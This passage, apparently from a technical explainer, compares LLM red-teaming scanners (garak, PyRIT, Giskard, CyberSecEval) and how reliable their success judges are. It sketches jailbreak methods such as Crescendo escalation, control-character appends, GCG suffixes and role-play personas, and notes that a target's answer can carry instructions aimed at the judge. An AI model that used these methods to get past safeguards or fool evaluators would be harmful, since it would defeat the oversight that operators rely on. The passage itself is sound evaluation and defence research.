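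PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, comes from Microsoft's AI red team. In 2024 it was a library of parts rather than a finished scanner. A tester chose a target, some prompts, any converters (which rewrite a prompt, for example by encoding it) and a scorer, and wrote a short program to connect them. In a single-step attack, the program sends one prompt and scores the answer. In a multi-turn attack, the tester gives an attacker LLM an objective, and it converses with the target until a scorer marks the objective as met or the conversation reaches its limit. Crescendo, one of the strategies PyRIT supports, starts with broad, harmless questions and narrows them step by step towards the harmful request.

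Brokman and colleagues found five kinds of scorer in PyRIT, all based on an LLM. One chooses between true and false, one assigns the answer to a category, one rates it from 1 to 5, and one estimates between 0 and 1 how far a conversation has met its objective. The fifth, a meta judge, assesses another scorer's verdict. Testers must set a cut-off for the graded scorers before calculating an ASR, and counting a 3 out of 5 as a success will give a higher rate than requiring a 4.

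Giskard, from a French company of the same name, tests applications more than bare models. The user describes the application in plain language, and the scan uses the description to write prompts. Giskard's *LLM Vulnerabilities* covers the version that the Fujitsu team tested. Giskard calls an attack together with its evaluator a detector, and two of the detectors in that version use no LLM beyond the target. The prompt injection detector replays a library of known prompts. The other appends a long run of control characters, such as carriage returns, to an ordinary question and compares the answer with the target's answer to the question alone. A large enough change counts as a vulnerability, even if the new answer is harmless nonsense.

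Giskard's remaining detectors use GPT-4 both to write prompts and to judge answers. The sycophancy detector writes pairs of questions that lean in opposite directions, such as which strategies could limit climate change and why such strategies fail. The judge then checks whether the target's two answers contradict each other. Other detectors first have an LLM derive safety requirements from the description, then test the target against them. This makes the tests specific, but the LLM can invent a requirement that the target was never meant to meet. In one case the target refused to help hack a school's computer system, and Giskard still recorded a failure because the generated requirement was that users have a way to report problems.

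These detectors also send few prompts. According to Giskard's *Detectors for LLM models*, the harmful content detector tests four requirements with five prompts each by default. Even if all 20 prompts fail, the 95% upper bound on the true attack success rate is about 14%.

Meta's CyberSecEval focuses on code and cyberattacks. Its insecure code tests give the target either an instruction to write code or the start of a program to complete. Three static analysis tools, which search code for patterns without running it, then check the result for weaknesses listed in a public catalogue, such as a function that can write past the end of a buffer. The requests are ordinary programming tasks, so the target has no reason to refuse and fails by writing insecure code.

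Other tests in the suite do involve an attack. One group consists of requests for help with steps of a cyberattack, and another tests prompt injection, which *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) added. *LLMSecCode* (2024), a study of secure coding, notes that a second LLM judges the answers in both groups. CyberSecEval therefore scores some classes with static evaluators and others with LLMs, so an average over its classes also mixes two scoring methods.

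### Mapping attack types to shared categories

The scanners use different names for their attacks, so the team sorted the attack types into broad categories. An appendix lists 21 attack types in four categories, but the results include a fifth, multi-turn attacks, which only PyRIT supplied.

| Category | garak | Giskard | PyRIT | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Role-play and other jailbreaks, AutoDAN, encoded requests, requests a model should refuse | Prompt injection, control characters | Single-step attacks | Prompt injection |
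| Gradient-based | Ready-made GCG suffixes | – | – | – |
| Context and continuation | Continuation of loaded text | Sycophancy, stereotypes, implausible output, harmful content, information disclosure, output formatting | – | – |
| Code generation | Malware | – | – | Insecure code, help with attacks, exploitation of vulnerabilities |
| Multi-turn | – | – | Conversations led by an attacker LLM | – |

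Only the jailbreak category has attacks from all four scanners, and those attacks test different things. CyberSecEval's check whether instructions in the user's text override the builder's instructions. Giskard's include the control-character attacks, which count as successful when the answer changes enough. Some of garak's role-play detectors look for a sign that the target has adopted the persona, such as the persona's name followed by a colon. A target that behaves consistently could therefore fail one scanner's jailbreak tests and pass another's.

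The code category combines two even less similar tests. garak prompts the model for malware, while CyberSecEval's insecure code tests prompt it for normal programs and check them for security mistakes. A model that writes malware without insecure functions would fail garak's test but could still pass CyberSecEval's. GPT-4o's ASR in this category was 65% with garak and 19.5% with CyberSecEval, but those numbers can't show which scanner is stricter.

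### What the four scans found

The next table gives the ASR for every scanner, category and model. Each scanner used its own prompts and its own evaluators.

| Scanner and category | Prompts | Command R | LLaMA 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak, jailbreak | 802 | 73.0% | 39.0% | 59.0% | 55.0% |
| garak, gradient-based | 41 | 48.0% | 36.0% | 51.0% | 50.0% |
| garak, context and continuation | 2,852 | 23.0% | 21.0% | 25.0% | 11.0% |
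| garak, code generation | 252 | 74.3% | 45.8% | 82.4% | 65.0% |
| PyRIT, jailbreak | 310 | 8.0% | 7.0% | 30.0% | 9.0% |
| PyRIT, multi-turn | 20 | 31.0% | 9.0% | 19.0% | 45.0% |
| Giskard, jailbreak | 90 | 56.7% | 10.0% | 17.8% | 7.8% |
| Giskard, context and continuation | 100 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 16.0% | 26.0% |
| CyberSecEval, jailbreak | 251 | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 48.6% |
| CyberSecEval, code generation | 757 | 10.0% | 13.5% | 13.8% | 19.5% |

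GPT-4o's jailbreak attack success rate is 55% with garak, 48.6% with CyberSecEval, 9% with PyRIT and 7.8% with Giskard. Someone who ran only one scanner could conclude that most jailbreak attempts on GPT-4o succeed or that fewer than one in ten do, depending on the scanner. For Command R, the rate ranges from 8% to 73%.

Although their scales differ, the scanners partly agree on which models are safer. LLaMA 3 has the lowest jailbreak ASR in three of the four scans, and in the Giskard scan it comes second to GPT-4o by two answers out of 90. Command R has the highest ASR in every scan except PyRIT's, where it does almost as well as LLaMA 3 and Mistral Small does far worse, at 30%. All four scanners agree on the order of only two of the six possible pairs of models, with LLaMA 3 more resistant than both Command R and Mistral Small.

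Several of the differences behind these rankings are also too small to trust. GPT-4o, Command R and LLaMA 3 are about six successes apart in the PyRIT scans, out of 310 prompts each. The CyberSecEval rates span six percentage points, and each rate, based on 251 prompts, has a sampling margin of about six points either way, so the results are consistent with all four models being equally vulnerable to its prompts. The garak scan has many more jailbreak prompts, and its gap between LLaMA 3 (39%) and GPT-4o (55%) is well outside sampling error if the prompts are reasonably independent.

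PyRIT's reported multi-turn rates include 31%, 9% and 19%, but 20 conversations that each succeed or fail can only give multiples of 5%. The team may have averaged repeated runs or graded scores. Either way, the best and worst models differ by only a few conversations.

Some PyRIT and Giskard attacks didn't come ready to run, so the Fujitsu researchers built them by following the tools' instructions. Another team could have written different instructions for the attacker LLM and obtained different rates, so PyRIT's rows partly reflect how the researchers used it.

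### How reliable the verdicts were

To check the evaluators, the researchers labelled 1,045 attacks and answers by hand and compared their labels with the scanners' verdicts. The sample included 350 prompts for garak, 260 for CyberSecEval, and 120 single-step prompts and 45 whole conversations for PyRIT. They then calculated a margin of error for each ASR. The largest, 26.4 points, is for garak's context and continuation category on Command R, and the researchers equate it with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. The ASR there was 23%, so the margin is larger than the rate itself. The same is true of eight of the 40 rates in the study, including all four of CyberSecEval's code generation rates.

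Some of the 40 margins of error are most likely fractions with a percent sign added by mistake, so that 0.12% means 12%. Nine are 0.2% or lower, while the other 31 are all at least 3%. garak's gradient-based category has margins of 0.12%, 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.2%. It has only 41 prompts, so at an ASR of 48% sampling alone would give a margin of about 15 points.

The researchers name PyRIT's evaluators as the most reliable because they have the lowest margins, but that ranking depends on how the nine tiny entries are read. As printed, PyRIT's eight margins average 8.1 points and Giskard's 8.8. If the tiny entries are fractions, the averages become 12.3 for PyRIT and 11.2 for Giskard.

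The labelled sample also makes the evaluators look more accurate than they are, and it covers the categories unevenly. The researchers left out any answer that wasn't a clear success or failure, and strict and lenient evaluators would differ most on the omitted answers. For garak's jailbreak category they labelled 120 prompts from a single collection of role-play jailbreaks, so the margin for the whole category, including encoded requests, is based on that collection alone. For the gradient-based category they labelled 60 prompts from an attack called "Knownbad Signature". The name suggests that it tests whether a model will reproduce known malicious strings, not whether optimised suffixes work. If so, the margins for GCG were measured on the evaluator for a different attack.

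### Better attacks or looser evaluators

A scanner can report a high ASR because its attacks are effective or because its evaluator accepts weak evidence of success. The comparison can't separate these explanations because both the attacks and the evaluator changed with each scanner.

GPT-4o's published jailbreak rates were 55% with garak and 9% with PyRIT, and any of three explanations could account for the difference. Both scanners' attacks may really succeed 9% of the time, with garak's detectors catching every success but also wrongly flagging about half of the failures. Both sets of attacks may instead succeed 55% of the time, with PyRIT's scorers missing five successes out of six. Or both evaluators may be accurate, and garak's attacks may succeed six times as often.

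The hand labels make it less likely that either of the first two explanations is enough on its own. The margin of error on that rate is 16.8 points for garak and 8.9 for PyRIT, so the true rate would be at least 38% for garak and at most 18% for PyRIT. The evaluator error the team measured is too small to account for the whole difference, which suggests that the attacks, or the definitions of success behind the labels, also differ. This inference depends on the quality of the labels, though, and garak's come from one collection of jailbreaks.

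The type of evaluator doesn't explain the pattern either. garak and Giskard both score these attacks without an LLM, and their rates on GPT-4o are 55% and 7.8%. PyRIT and CyberSecEval both use an LLM judge, and their rates are 9% and 48.6%.

Any single evaluator can also have a fault that pushes its rate in one direction. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of tools for LLM-driven penetration testing, cites an entry in PyRIT's public issue tracker. According to the entry's title, PyRIT's scorers count blocked, hedged, errored and unscoreable answers as failed attacks, and so under-report jailbreaks. The entry was on the tracker by August 2026, and nobody has shown that PyRIT's 2024 version had the same fault. If it did, part of PyRIT's low rate would come from answers that no scorer had properly assessed.

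Separating the two causes would require running every evaluator on every scanner's answers. Four scanners give 16 combinations of attacks and evaluator, and Brokman and colleagues observed the four in which a scanner scored its own attacks. The other twelve would need only the stored answers to the jailbreak prompts, which total 1,453 per model. Some combinations would be meaningless, since a detector that looks for a persona's name can't find it in an answer to a PyRIT prompt that never mentioned the persona. But the general-purpose judges could be swapped, and the next section describes experiments that do this.

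### Averaging categories or pooling prompts

Scanner reports usually open with an overall figure, such as the mean attack success rate, and there is more than one way to calculate it. garak's results for Command R show how much the choice matters. The four category rates are 73%, 48%, 23% and 74.3%, and their mean is 54.6%. Pooling instead adds up the estimated successes and divides by the number of prompts:

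(0.73 × 802 + 0.48 × 41 + 0.23 × 2,852 + 0.743 × 252) / 3,947 = 36.7%

Both calculations use the same answers. The pooled rate is 18 points lower because 2,852 of the 3,947 prompts, or 72%, belong to context and continuation, where attacks succeed least often.

The choice can also change which model looks safest, as the same two calculations for all four models show.

| garak, overall ASR | Command R | LLaMA 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
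|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the four category rates | 54.6% | 35.5% | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| All 3,947 prompts pooled | 36.7% | 26.4% | 35.8% | 23.8% |

In the garak scan, LLaMA 3 has the lowest mean attack success rate (ASR) across the four categories, but GPT-4o has the lowest pooled ASR. The rankings differ because LLaMA 3 does better than GPT-4o in three categories, while GPT-4o does much better in the largest one, with an ASR of 11% against 21%.

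Pooling weights each category by the number of prompts the scanner's developers happened to collect for it. If they doubled the continuation prompts and the success rates stayed the same, Command R's pooled ASR would fall to about 31% even though the model had not changed. The mean ignores category size, so each of the 41 GCG prompts has about 70 times the influence of a continuation prompt, and a few suffixes that succeed by chance can shift the overall score.

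A second disadvantage of pooling in this study is that it gives the most weight to the category with the least reliable verdicts. If the evaluator's 26.4-point margin on Command R applied in full in either direction, the pooled ASR could be from 20% to 56%. The mean would range only from 49% to 61%, since that category makes up a quarter of it. These ranges leave out the other three categories' margins.

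A statistical model can reduce the influence of prompt count. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of text) and uses a Bayesian hierarchical model that accounts for the dependence between similar prompts. The study applied it to four garak attacks after reviewing whether the attacks' success checks were accurate. A method like this keeps hundreds of near-copies from counting as separate tests, but it can't determine how much a jailbreak matters compared with a piece of malware, which depends on the application. A company whose chatbot never writes code could leave out the code category, and it should report the rates for the categories it kept instead of a total.

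### Choosing among the scanners

The Fujitsu team places the four tools on a scale from ready-to-use to do-it-yourself. It recommends garak, which has the largest test suite, to organisations that use LLMs for many purposes, but notes that garak's reliance on fixed prompts makes it harder to adapt. It recommends Giskard to teams that want tests for a specific application without writing them by hand. PyRIT lets the tester control both the attacker LLM and the evaluator LLM, so the team recommends it to experienced red teams that write their own tests and can put significant effort into the prompts. It recommends CyberSecEval to organisations that use models to write code.

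The advice covers what each tool can test, which the study documents well, but it gives less help in deciding which scanner's results to trust. To address this, Brokman and colleagues propose that regulators set a minimum evaluator accuracy for each attack class, and that a scanner that misses the minimum for a class shouldn't count as testing for it. With a minimum of, say, 80%, garak's 37% error rate would have disqualified its largest category on Command R. They also suggest a shared platform where developers could benchmark their scanners against one another.

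Much of the practical advice is out of date, especially for PyRIT. In 2024 PyRIT produced no report, so the team had to illustrate the results with console screenshots. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* now describes a scanner that runs packaged scenarios, each combining attack strategies, datasets and scoring, and reports the results. Microsoft's *PyRIT*, the project's page on the Python Package Index, also lists a graphical interface. A tester can now run a first scan without writing a program, but that scan uses the packaged scoring.

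Giskard changed even more. The company rewrote its library because the old one forced conversations into tables and depended on too many other packages (Messiaen and Berenstein, 2026, *Announcing Giskard OSS v3*). Giskard's *Scan Vulnerabilities* describes the new scan's seven attack generators, which include Crescendo, GCG suffixes, and a multi-turn attack whose attacker LLM changes its strategy during the conversation. The user chooses the LLM that writes and judges the scenarios, so two scans of the same target can use different evaluators. A second scan also writes new attacks, so the company recommends saving the generated suite to keep results comparable. It warns that "a clean run is not a certificate".

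The old Giskard scan still needs to be used with care because its vulnerability data is dated. Giskard's *Generate security tests with LLM Scan* notes that the open-source vulnerability database is based on 2023 data and isn't regularly updated. The company's broader tests are in a paid product, which has more than 40 probes, compared with nine detectors in the free version (Rivera Campos, 2025, *New LLM vulnerability scanner for dynamic & multi-turn Red Teaming*).

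The fourth version of Meta's CyberSecEval also tests whether a model can write convincing phishing messages, carry out a cyberattack on its own and repair vulnerable code. Several of these tests measure capability, so a high score can be good for a defender, which makes the scores unsuitable for averaging with an ASR. garak now has the calibration, tiers and intents described in the previous section. NVIDIA also now documents quality metrics for garak's detectors, and these metrics are directly relevant to the Fujitsu team's main complaint.

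Some of the tools can now also run garak's attacks. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scan* lists a garak scenario among its examples, and Giskard's *Run Garak and DeepTeam Scanners* explains how to launch garak from Giskard. If a tester gets similar results from two of these tools, both may have run the same garak attacks, so it's worth comparing their attack lists before treating the second result as confirmation.

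Fujitsu has a commercial interest in this subject. On 12 December 2024, it announced an LLM vulnerability scanner developed with Ben-Gurion University, which it said covered more than 3,500 vulnerabilities. By March 2026, Fujitsu's *Why AI Security is the New C-Suite Mandate* (2026) was advertising more than 9,000. These counts measure the size of a test collection, not how accurately the product scores answers, and Fujitsu's own researchers found that the open-source tools lacked scoring accuracy.

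Fujitsu sells a scanner, so it benefits from the finding that free scanners are unreliable. Its *Collaboration among AI agents specialized in security* (2024) also announced field trials with Cohere, the developer of Command R. The published rates show no sign of favouring Cohere, since Command R had the highest jailbreak ASR with three of the four scanners. The team released its labelled prompts and answers, so other researchers can check the verdicts.

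## The same answers scored by different evaluators

The four-scanner comparison couldn't show whether the scanners disagreed because of their attacks or their evaluators, since both differed between scanners. In March 2026, Erez and colleagues, another team at Fujitsu, stored the answers from a set of garak scans and scored them with different evaluators, so any change in the attack success rate (ASR) had to come from the scoring.

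### Swapping the evaluator in garak

The team ran garak 0.13.2, with 25 attack categories, against Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. About 82% of garak's built-in evaluators followed fixed rules, and the rest used a model. The team scanned each model three times at temperature zero, sending up to 100 prompts per category in each scan. The paper reports 23,000 prompt and answer pairs, but its appendix lists at most 1,800 per scan, which would make no more than 16,200 across nine scans. Repeating a scan at temperature zero adds little independent evidence, and counting only one scan per model leaves roughly 5,400 answers.

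The team first compared garak's default evaluators with an LLM judge, Grok-4.1, which worked from one general set of instructions for deciding whether an attack had succeeded. For each category they calculated the evaluator disagreement rate, D, which is the share of identical prompt and answer pairs that two evaluators label differently:

D = (1/N) × Σ [E₁(x, M(x)) ≠ E₂(x, M(x))]

The symbols mean the same as in the ASR formula, and the bracket equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. The calculation doesn't assume either evaluator is right. Erez and colleagues flagged every category with a D above 0.05, a cut-off they chose as a small practical value.

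Of the 25 categories, 22 exceeded it, and six had a D above 0.50. The highest D was 0.97, in the Misleading category, which tests whether a model goes along with false claims. The lowest was 0.013, in the category whose task is to continue a loaded piece of text.

Two evaluators can have a high D and still report the same ASR. If each flags 30 answers out of 100 and they have none in common, D is 0.60 but both ASRs are 30%. The gap between two ASRs is never larger than D, and it equals D only when every disagreement goes the same way. Erez and colleagues take a D above 0.50 to mean that the choice of evaluator largely determines the ASR, which is likely but doesn't follow from D alone. Even when the ASRs match, a developer would fix different failures depending on which evaluator they used.

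### Which evaluator was right

When two evaluators disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The team therefore used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a verifier. It received the goal of the attack, the prompt and the answer, worked through a short series of checks, and labeled the answer without seeing the other evaluators' labels. The team defined an evaluator's accuracy as how often it agreed with the verifier. On average over 22 categories, garak's own evaluators were 72% accurate and the Grok judge was 89% accurate.

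The table shows accuracy for nine of the 22 categories, along with a majority vote of three LLM judges (Grok-4.1, GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4).

| Attack category | garak's own evaluator | Grok-4.1 | Majority of three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims (Misleading) | 2.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Malware requests | 20.7% | 95.3% | 95.0% |
| Drifting into training text (Divergence) | 37.0% | 100.0% | 99.1% |
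| Controversial topics | 51.2% | 59.5% | 62.5% |
| Role-play jailbreaks (DAN) | 65.7% | 92.3% | 85.7% |
| Encoded requests | 71.7% | 73.7% | 79.3% |
| Automatically refined jailbreaks (TAP) | 82.1% | 74.6% | 94.0% |
| Replay of training text | 88.0% | 79.0% | 64.0% |
| Instructions hidden in documents | 89.3% | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| Mean of all 22 | 72.4% | 89.3% | 88.1% |

Most of the 17-point gap comes from the first three rows. Without them, garak's evaluators average 81% and Grok 88%. One evaluator is right only 2% of the time, so reversing all its labels would make it 98% accurate. Random mistakes can't produce accuracy that far below a coin toss. Reversed labels or an opposite definition of success could, and either would be easy to fix. Reversing the labels in that one category would raise garak's average from 72% to about 77% without any LLM judge.

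garak's evaluators beat Grok in four categories, but two of those wins are negligible. On terminal escape codes the scores were 89.3% and 89.0%, and on a test that asks for known virus and spam signatures they were 100% and 97.8%, which fits a difference of one answer in 45. The clearest win was on the replay of training text. A rule can compare the answer with the original passage there, while an LLM judge may not know whether the words are a real quotation. In the fourth category, TAP, Phi-4 did better than both, at 94%, so the problem there was probably Grok and not LLM judges in general.

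No evaluator exceeded 62.5% accuracy on controversial topics. Erez and colleagues suggest that when every evaluator does badly on an attack, its definition of success may be ambiguous, and that the scanner's developers should rewrite or drop the attack.

### Voting and selective replacement

Majority voting was 88.1% accurate, less than the best single judge, Grok (89.3%), but more than GPT-4o (85.3%) and Phi-4 (82.0%). Two weaker judges can outvote a stronger one, and this hurt accuracy badly on the replay of training text. Voting can still help, because a tester usually doesn't know beforehand which judge is best.

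Replacing a few of garak's evaluators with Grok gave most of the gain in accuracy. The team started with the categories where Grok improved accuracy most, then added the others in groups. The first few replacements raised average accuracy from 72% to 81.9% and added $0.15 to a scan that cost about $15. The next group brought it to 88.6%, for a total added cost of $1.66. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 replacements, then fell to 89.3% when Grok judged every category, at an extra cost of $5.25. Nearly half of the judge's input tokens went to one category, instructions hidden in documents, because its prompts are long. Grok improved accuracy by only two points there, so a tester on a tight budget could keep garak's evaluator for that category.

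The team chose the order of replacement and measured the improvement on the same answers, so the gain from stopping at 17, only 0.6 points, could disappear on new answers. The advice to start with a few bad categories is much safer, since those gains reach 60 points or more.

### How far to trust the verifier

The verifier is also a language model, so the accuracy figures depend on its labels being correct. To check them, the team's first author labelled 200 answers by hand, about eight from each of 25 categories. The verifier agreed with 93% of these labels (95% interval about 89% to 96%), and Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.85. Only one person labelled the answers, so the study doesn't measure how often two people would have disagreed.

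A verifier that differs from a human on 7% of answers can shift another evaluator's measured accuracy by at most 7 points. In the worst case, the true accuracy would be about 79% for garak's evaluators and about 82% for Grok. Grok is therefore still more accurate on average if the verifier's 93% agreement with a human applies to all the answers, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Grok and GPT-5.2 may also share some mistakes because they are both LLMs, which would make Grok look better than it is.

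Ten of the verifier's 14 mistakes in the 200 were failed attacks that it counted as successes. Seven of those ten involved encoded requests or terminal codes, where the verifier accepted a partial decoding although the attack called for the full text. Its instructions help explain this, since they tell it to count an answer that "satisfies, advances, or meaningfully complies with" the goal, while garak's string matchers check for the complete result. Some of the disagreement in the study is therefore about what counts as success, and better judging wouldn't remove it.

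Chouldechova and colleagues separate two steps. A tester first has to define the behaviour that counts as a success, and then build an evaluator that detects it. Their example of a useless definition is an answer that contains the word "hibiscus", which a string matcher would detect perfectly, though its results would not measure safety. Checking an evaluator's agreement with a verifier tests only the detection step.

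Erez and colleagues also used the accuracy figures to put a range around each ASR. If Grok agrees with the verifier on 80% of the answers in a category, the range is 20 points either way. The abstract gives a maximum of 33 points, though Grok's 59.5% accuracy on controversial topics implies about 40. These ranges understate the uncertainty in an ordinary garak scan because they come from comparing two LLMs and leave out garak's default evaluators, which were usually less accurate.

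### Typical mistakes

Brokman and colleagues, the Fujitsu team behind the 2024 comparison, published examples of evaluator errors. In one, a target took on a jailbreak persona and said it was willing to produce unethical content. Giskard's evaluator treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal and recorded the answer as safe. In another, garak's detector looked for the persona's name followed by a colon, and missed an answer that used the name without the colon. The team counts this as an error, but the rest of the answer was harmless talk about safety, so a tester looking for harmful output would have agreed with the detector.

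Evaluators that match words without considering context can also inflate the ASR. *Agentic Security* describes a scan that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the attacker's harmful phrase.

LLM judges read context better but have trouble with mixed answers. In one of the Fujitsu examples, a jailbreak asked for two answers to the same question, one ordinary and one unrestricted. The target refused in the first and gave the requested advice in the second. PyRIT's judge identified the harmful part but marked the attack as a failure because it counted any refusal as failure. Song (2026) describes how PyRIT's team tests its evaluators in *Scoring Scorers*, and reports that harmful answers wrapped in disclaimers and polite language sometimes got past the judge. The judge also flagged some answers that were merely off topic or only sounded dangerous.

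One remedy is to ask a judge fewer things at once. Microsoft recommends one LLM call to detect a refusal and a second to rate the severity of the answer. The tester must still decide how much partial compliance counts as a success. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, sets its default threshold at 0.3, the score for partial compliance, according to its documentation page *Scoring attacks*. It therefore counts an attack as a breach even if the target only engaged with it or leaked a little. This setting catches near misses and produces a higher ASR than a tool that requires a full violation.

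CyberSecEval's judge wrongly passed an answer that contained working code for keeping an attacker's servers hard to trace, and gave no explanation. PyRIT and Giskard ask their judges for reasons, which makes such mistakes easier to find. *Rethinking CyberSecEval* (Hariharan, Ali Majid and colleagues, 2024) criticizes CyberSecEval's rule-based scoring, mainly its method of detecting insecure code.

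An attacker can get the target to include an instruction to the judge in its answer, so *Agentic Security* advises passing the answer to the judge as clearly delimited data. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found in *Safer or Luckier?* that irrelevant features of an answer can also sway LLM safety judges.

### Answers that nobody could score

According to the complaint on PyRIT's issue tracker, its scorers count blocked, errored and other unscoreable answers as failed attacks. This would matter most when successful attacks are the ones most likely to go unscored. *Agentic Security* argues that this is usually the case, because a filter is more likely to cut off an answer when the attack is working.

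Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 of 1,000 attacks succeed. The evaluator can't score 120 of the successes or 35 of the failures, but labels the rest correctly. A scanner that counts unscored answers as failures reports 180 successes in 1,000, or 18%. A scanner that excludes them, as garak does, reports 180 in 845, or 21%. Both are well below the true 30%. Excluding unscored answers removes only part of the bias, so the report should also give their number. Here the tester could say that the ASR lies between 18% and 33.5%, depending on how many of the 155 unscored answers were successes.

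Tools differ in how they record errors, blocked answers and answers that the scorer couldn't judge. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, which covers Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute, separates a verdict on the model, an error during scoring and an answer that the scorer couldn't judge. PyRIT now records outcomes other than success and failure. DefectDojo, a platform that collects findings from security tools, lists four PyRIT outcomes, including "undetermined" and "error", and recommends that a person read the undetermined conversations. Microsoft says that PyRIT's refusal scorer treats a fully blocked answer as a refusal without using an LLM judge, but sends a partly blocked answer to the judge because it still has content. A fully blocked answer is a fair pass for an application that includes the filter, but it is much weaker evidence about the model behind the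 filter.

### Measured error rates in PyRIT and garak

PyRIT's team and outside experts spent months labelling several hundred answers by hand to test PyRIT's evaluators. The labels cover its true/false scorers and its harm scorers, which rate severity from 0 to 1. Song explains that evaluators of the same type can give different verdicts if their judge model, instructions or temperature differ. PyRIT gives each configuration its own identifier and stores the test results under it. When a tester runs a packaged scan, PyRIT prints the stored error rates next to the attack results if somebody has tested that exact configuration.

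Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* gives results for several of these combinations. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 395 answers, of which human labellers judged 191 to be successful attacks. The number of answers each evaluator flagged can be calculated from these percentages. All three evaluators in the table use GPT-4o.

| Evaluator | Accuracy | Real successes flagged (of 191) | Failures wrongly flagged (of 204) | ASR on these answers |
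|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts anything except a refusal as a success | 83.3% | 183 | 58 | 61.0% |
| Asks whether the objective was met, version A | 81.3% | 134 | 17 | 38.2% |
| Asks whether the objective was met, version B | 74.2% | 105 | 16 | 30.6% |
| Human labels | – | 191 | 0 | 48.4% |

The first two evaluators are about equally accurate, but their ASRs differ by almost 23 points. The refusal check catches nearly every success but also flags more than a quarter of the failures, while version A misses more successes but flags fewer failures. Microsoft's listing shows the same model and temperature for versions A and B, so the difference between them must come from a setting the listing omits, perhaps the judge's instructions.

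Nearly half of the answers in this set are successful attacks, which is unusual for a scan of a well-defended model. If only 2% of attacks really succeeded and the error rates stayed the same, the refusal check would give a success rate of about 30%, and version A would give about 10%.

The accuracy of the harm scorers varies by subject. For violence, a GPT-4o judge's ratings differed from human ratings by 0.16 on average. For answers about exploiting software, a GPT-4o judge had an average error of 0.34, which is more than a full step on a five-point scale. A tester who used the same threshold for both subjects would get less reliable results for software exploitation.

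garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes a similar programme for garak's detectors. The developers test them on answers labelled "hit" or "pass", with labels from both people and LLMs. They calculate precision, which is the share of flagged answers that are real hits, and recall, the share of real hits that the detector flags. They rank detectors by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two:

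F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector is "excellent" above 0.8, "good" above 0.6, "moderate" above 0.4, "poor" above 0.2 and "critical" at 0.2 or below. With at least 50 labelled answers, garak can add a bootstrapped interval. The developers warn that F1 may mean less for string matchers. A detector that searches for a persona's name works as intended, and a low score shows only that some successful attacks in the test set produced answers without the name.

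F1 also depends on how common hits are in the test set. garak's example record shows a detector that catches 90% of hits and correctly passes 75% of the other answers. Its F1 is 0.85, which makes it "excellent". In a scan where 5% of attacks succeed, the same detector would flag 45 real hits and about 238 false ones per 1,000 answers. Its precision would be 16% and its F1 0.27, or "poor". Testers should therefore check the record's hit recall and pass recall (also known as sensitivity and specificity) rather than rely on the tier, because these two rates don't depend on the share of real hits.

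### Correcting a reported rate

If both rates are available, a tester can estimate the true success rate from the observed one. Sensitivity is the true positive rate, and specificity is one minus the false positive rate. Rearranging the formula for the expected ASR gives:

true rate = (observed ASR + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a scanner reports an ASR of 20%. The largest error rate that Brokman and colleagues found in detecting successful attacks was 37%, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 0.63. They give no specificity, so this example assumes 0.95. The estimated true rate is (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.63 − 0.05) = 0.15 / 0.58, or about 26%. This is higher than the reported rate because the missed successes outnumber the failed attacks counted as successes.

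The answer depends heavily on the assumed specificity.

| Specificity | Estimated true rate (observed ASR 20%, sensitivity 0.63) |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 32% |
| 0.95 | 26% |
| 0.90 | 19% |
| 0.80 | 0% |

In the last row, false positives alone would explain every hit. The correction also widens the sampling error. If the 20% came from 100 answers, its 95% interval would be about 13% to 29% before correction and 14% to 41% after correction with a specificity of 0.95. The corrected interval still assumes that the two error rates are known exactly, but they come from a limited set of labelled answers, and an evaluator may make different mistakes on another model's answers.

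If a target gives 100 safe answers and the evaluator has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of no hits is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. The scan will therefore report at least one successful attack 99.4% of the time. garak's default Auditor scan collects about 79,000 answers, so the same evaluator would produce almost 4,000 false hits from a safe model.

For the chance of any false hit in 100 safe answers to stay below 5%, the evaluator could wrongly flag no more than about one safe answer in 2,000. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would require the evaluator to score about 6,000 labelled safe answers without a mistake. PyRIT's set appears to contain 204. A tester can't expect an evaluator that good, so someone has to check the hits.

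A second evaluator can reduce the amount of checking. *Agentic Security* works through a case with illustrative error rates, in which 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed. A string matcher catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 285 failures, so 14% of its hits are real. An LLM judge then reviews only the 330 flagged answers and keeps 85% of the real hits and 10% of the false ones. That leaves about 38 real hits and 29 false ones, so 57% are real. However, the pair misses 12 successes, while the string matcher alone missed five.

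These figures assume that the two evaluators make independent mistakes. If the judge makes mistakes on the same answers as the first evaluator, it removes few of the false hits. *Agentic Security* therefore recommends a second evaluator that comes from another model provider or checks a different kind of evidence, and warns that two prompts to the same model give little protection.

Rescoring stored answers works well for single prompts but less well for multi-turn attacks. If PyRIT's scorer wrongly marks the objective as met, the conversation ends before the attack can succeed, and a better evaluator that reads the transcript later will record the attack as a failure. The tester would have to run the attack again with the better evaluator in place.

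## Jailbreak Foundry: many published attacks under one dataset and one judge

Rescoring stored answers isolates the effect of the evaluator. Comparing attacks or models fairly also requires keeping the harmful requests and model settings constant. Researchers usually do this with a grid, running every attack against every model with the same requests and judge.

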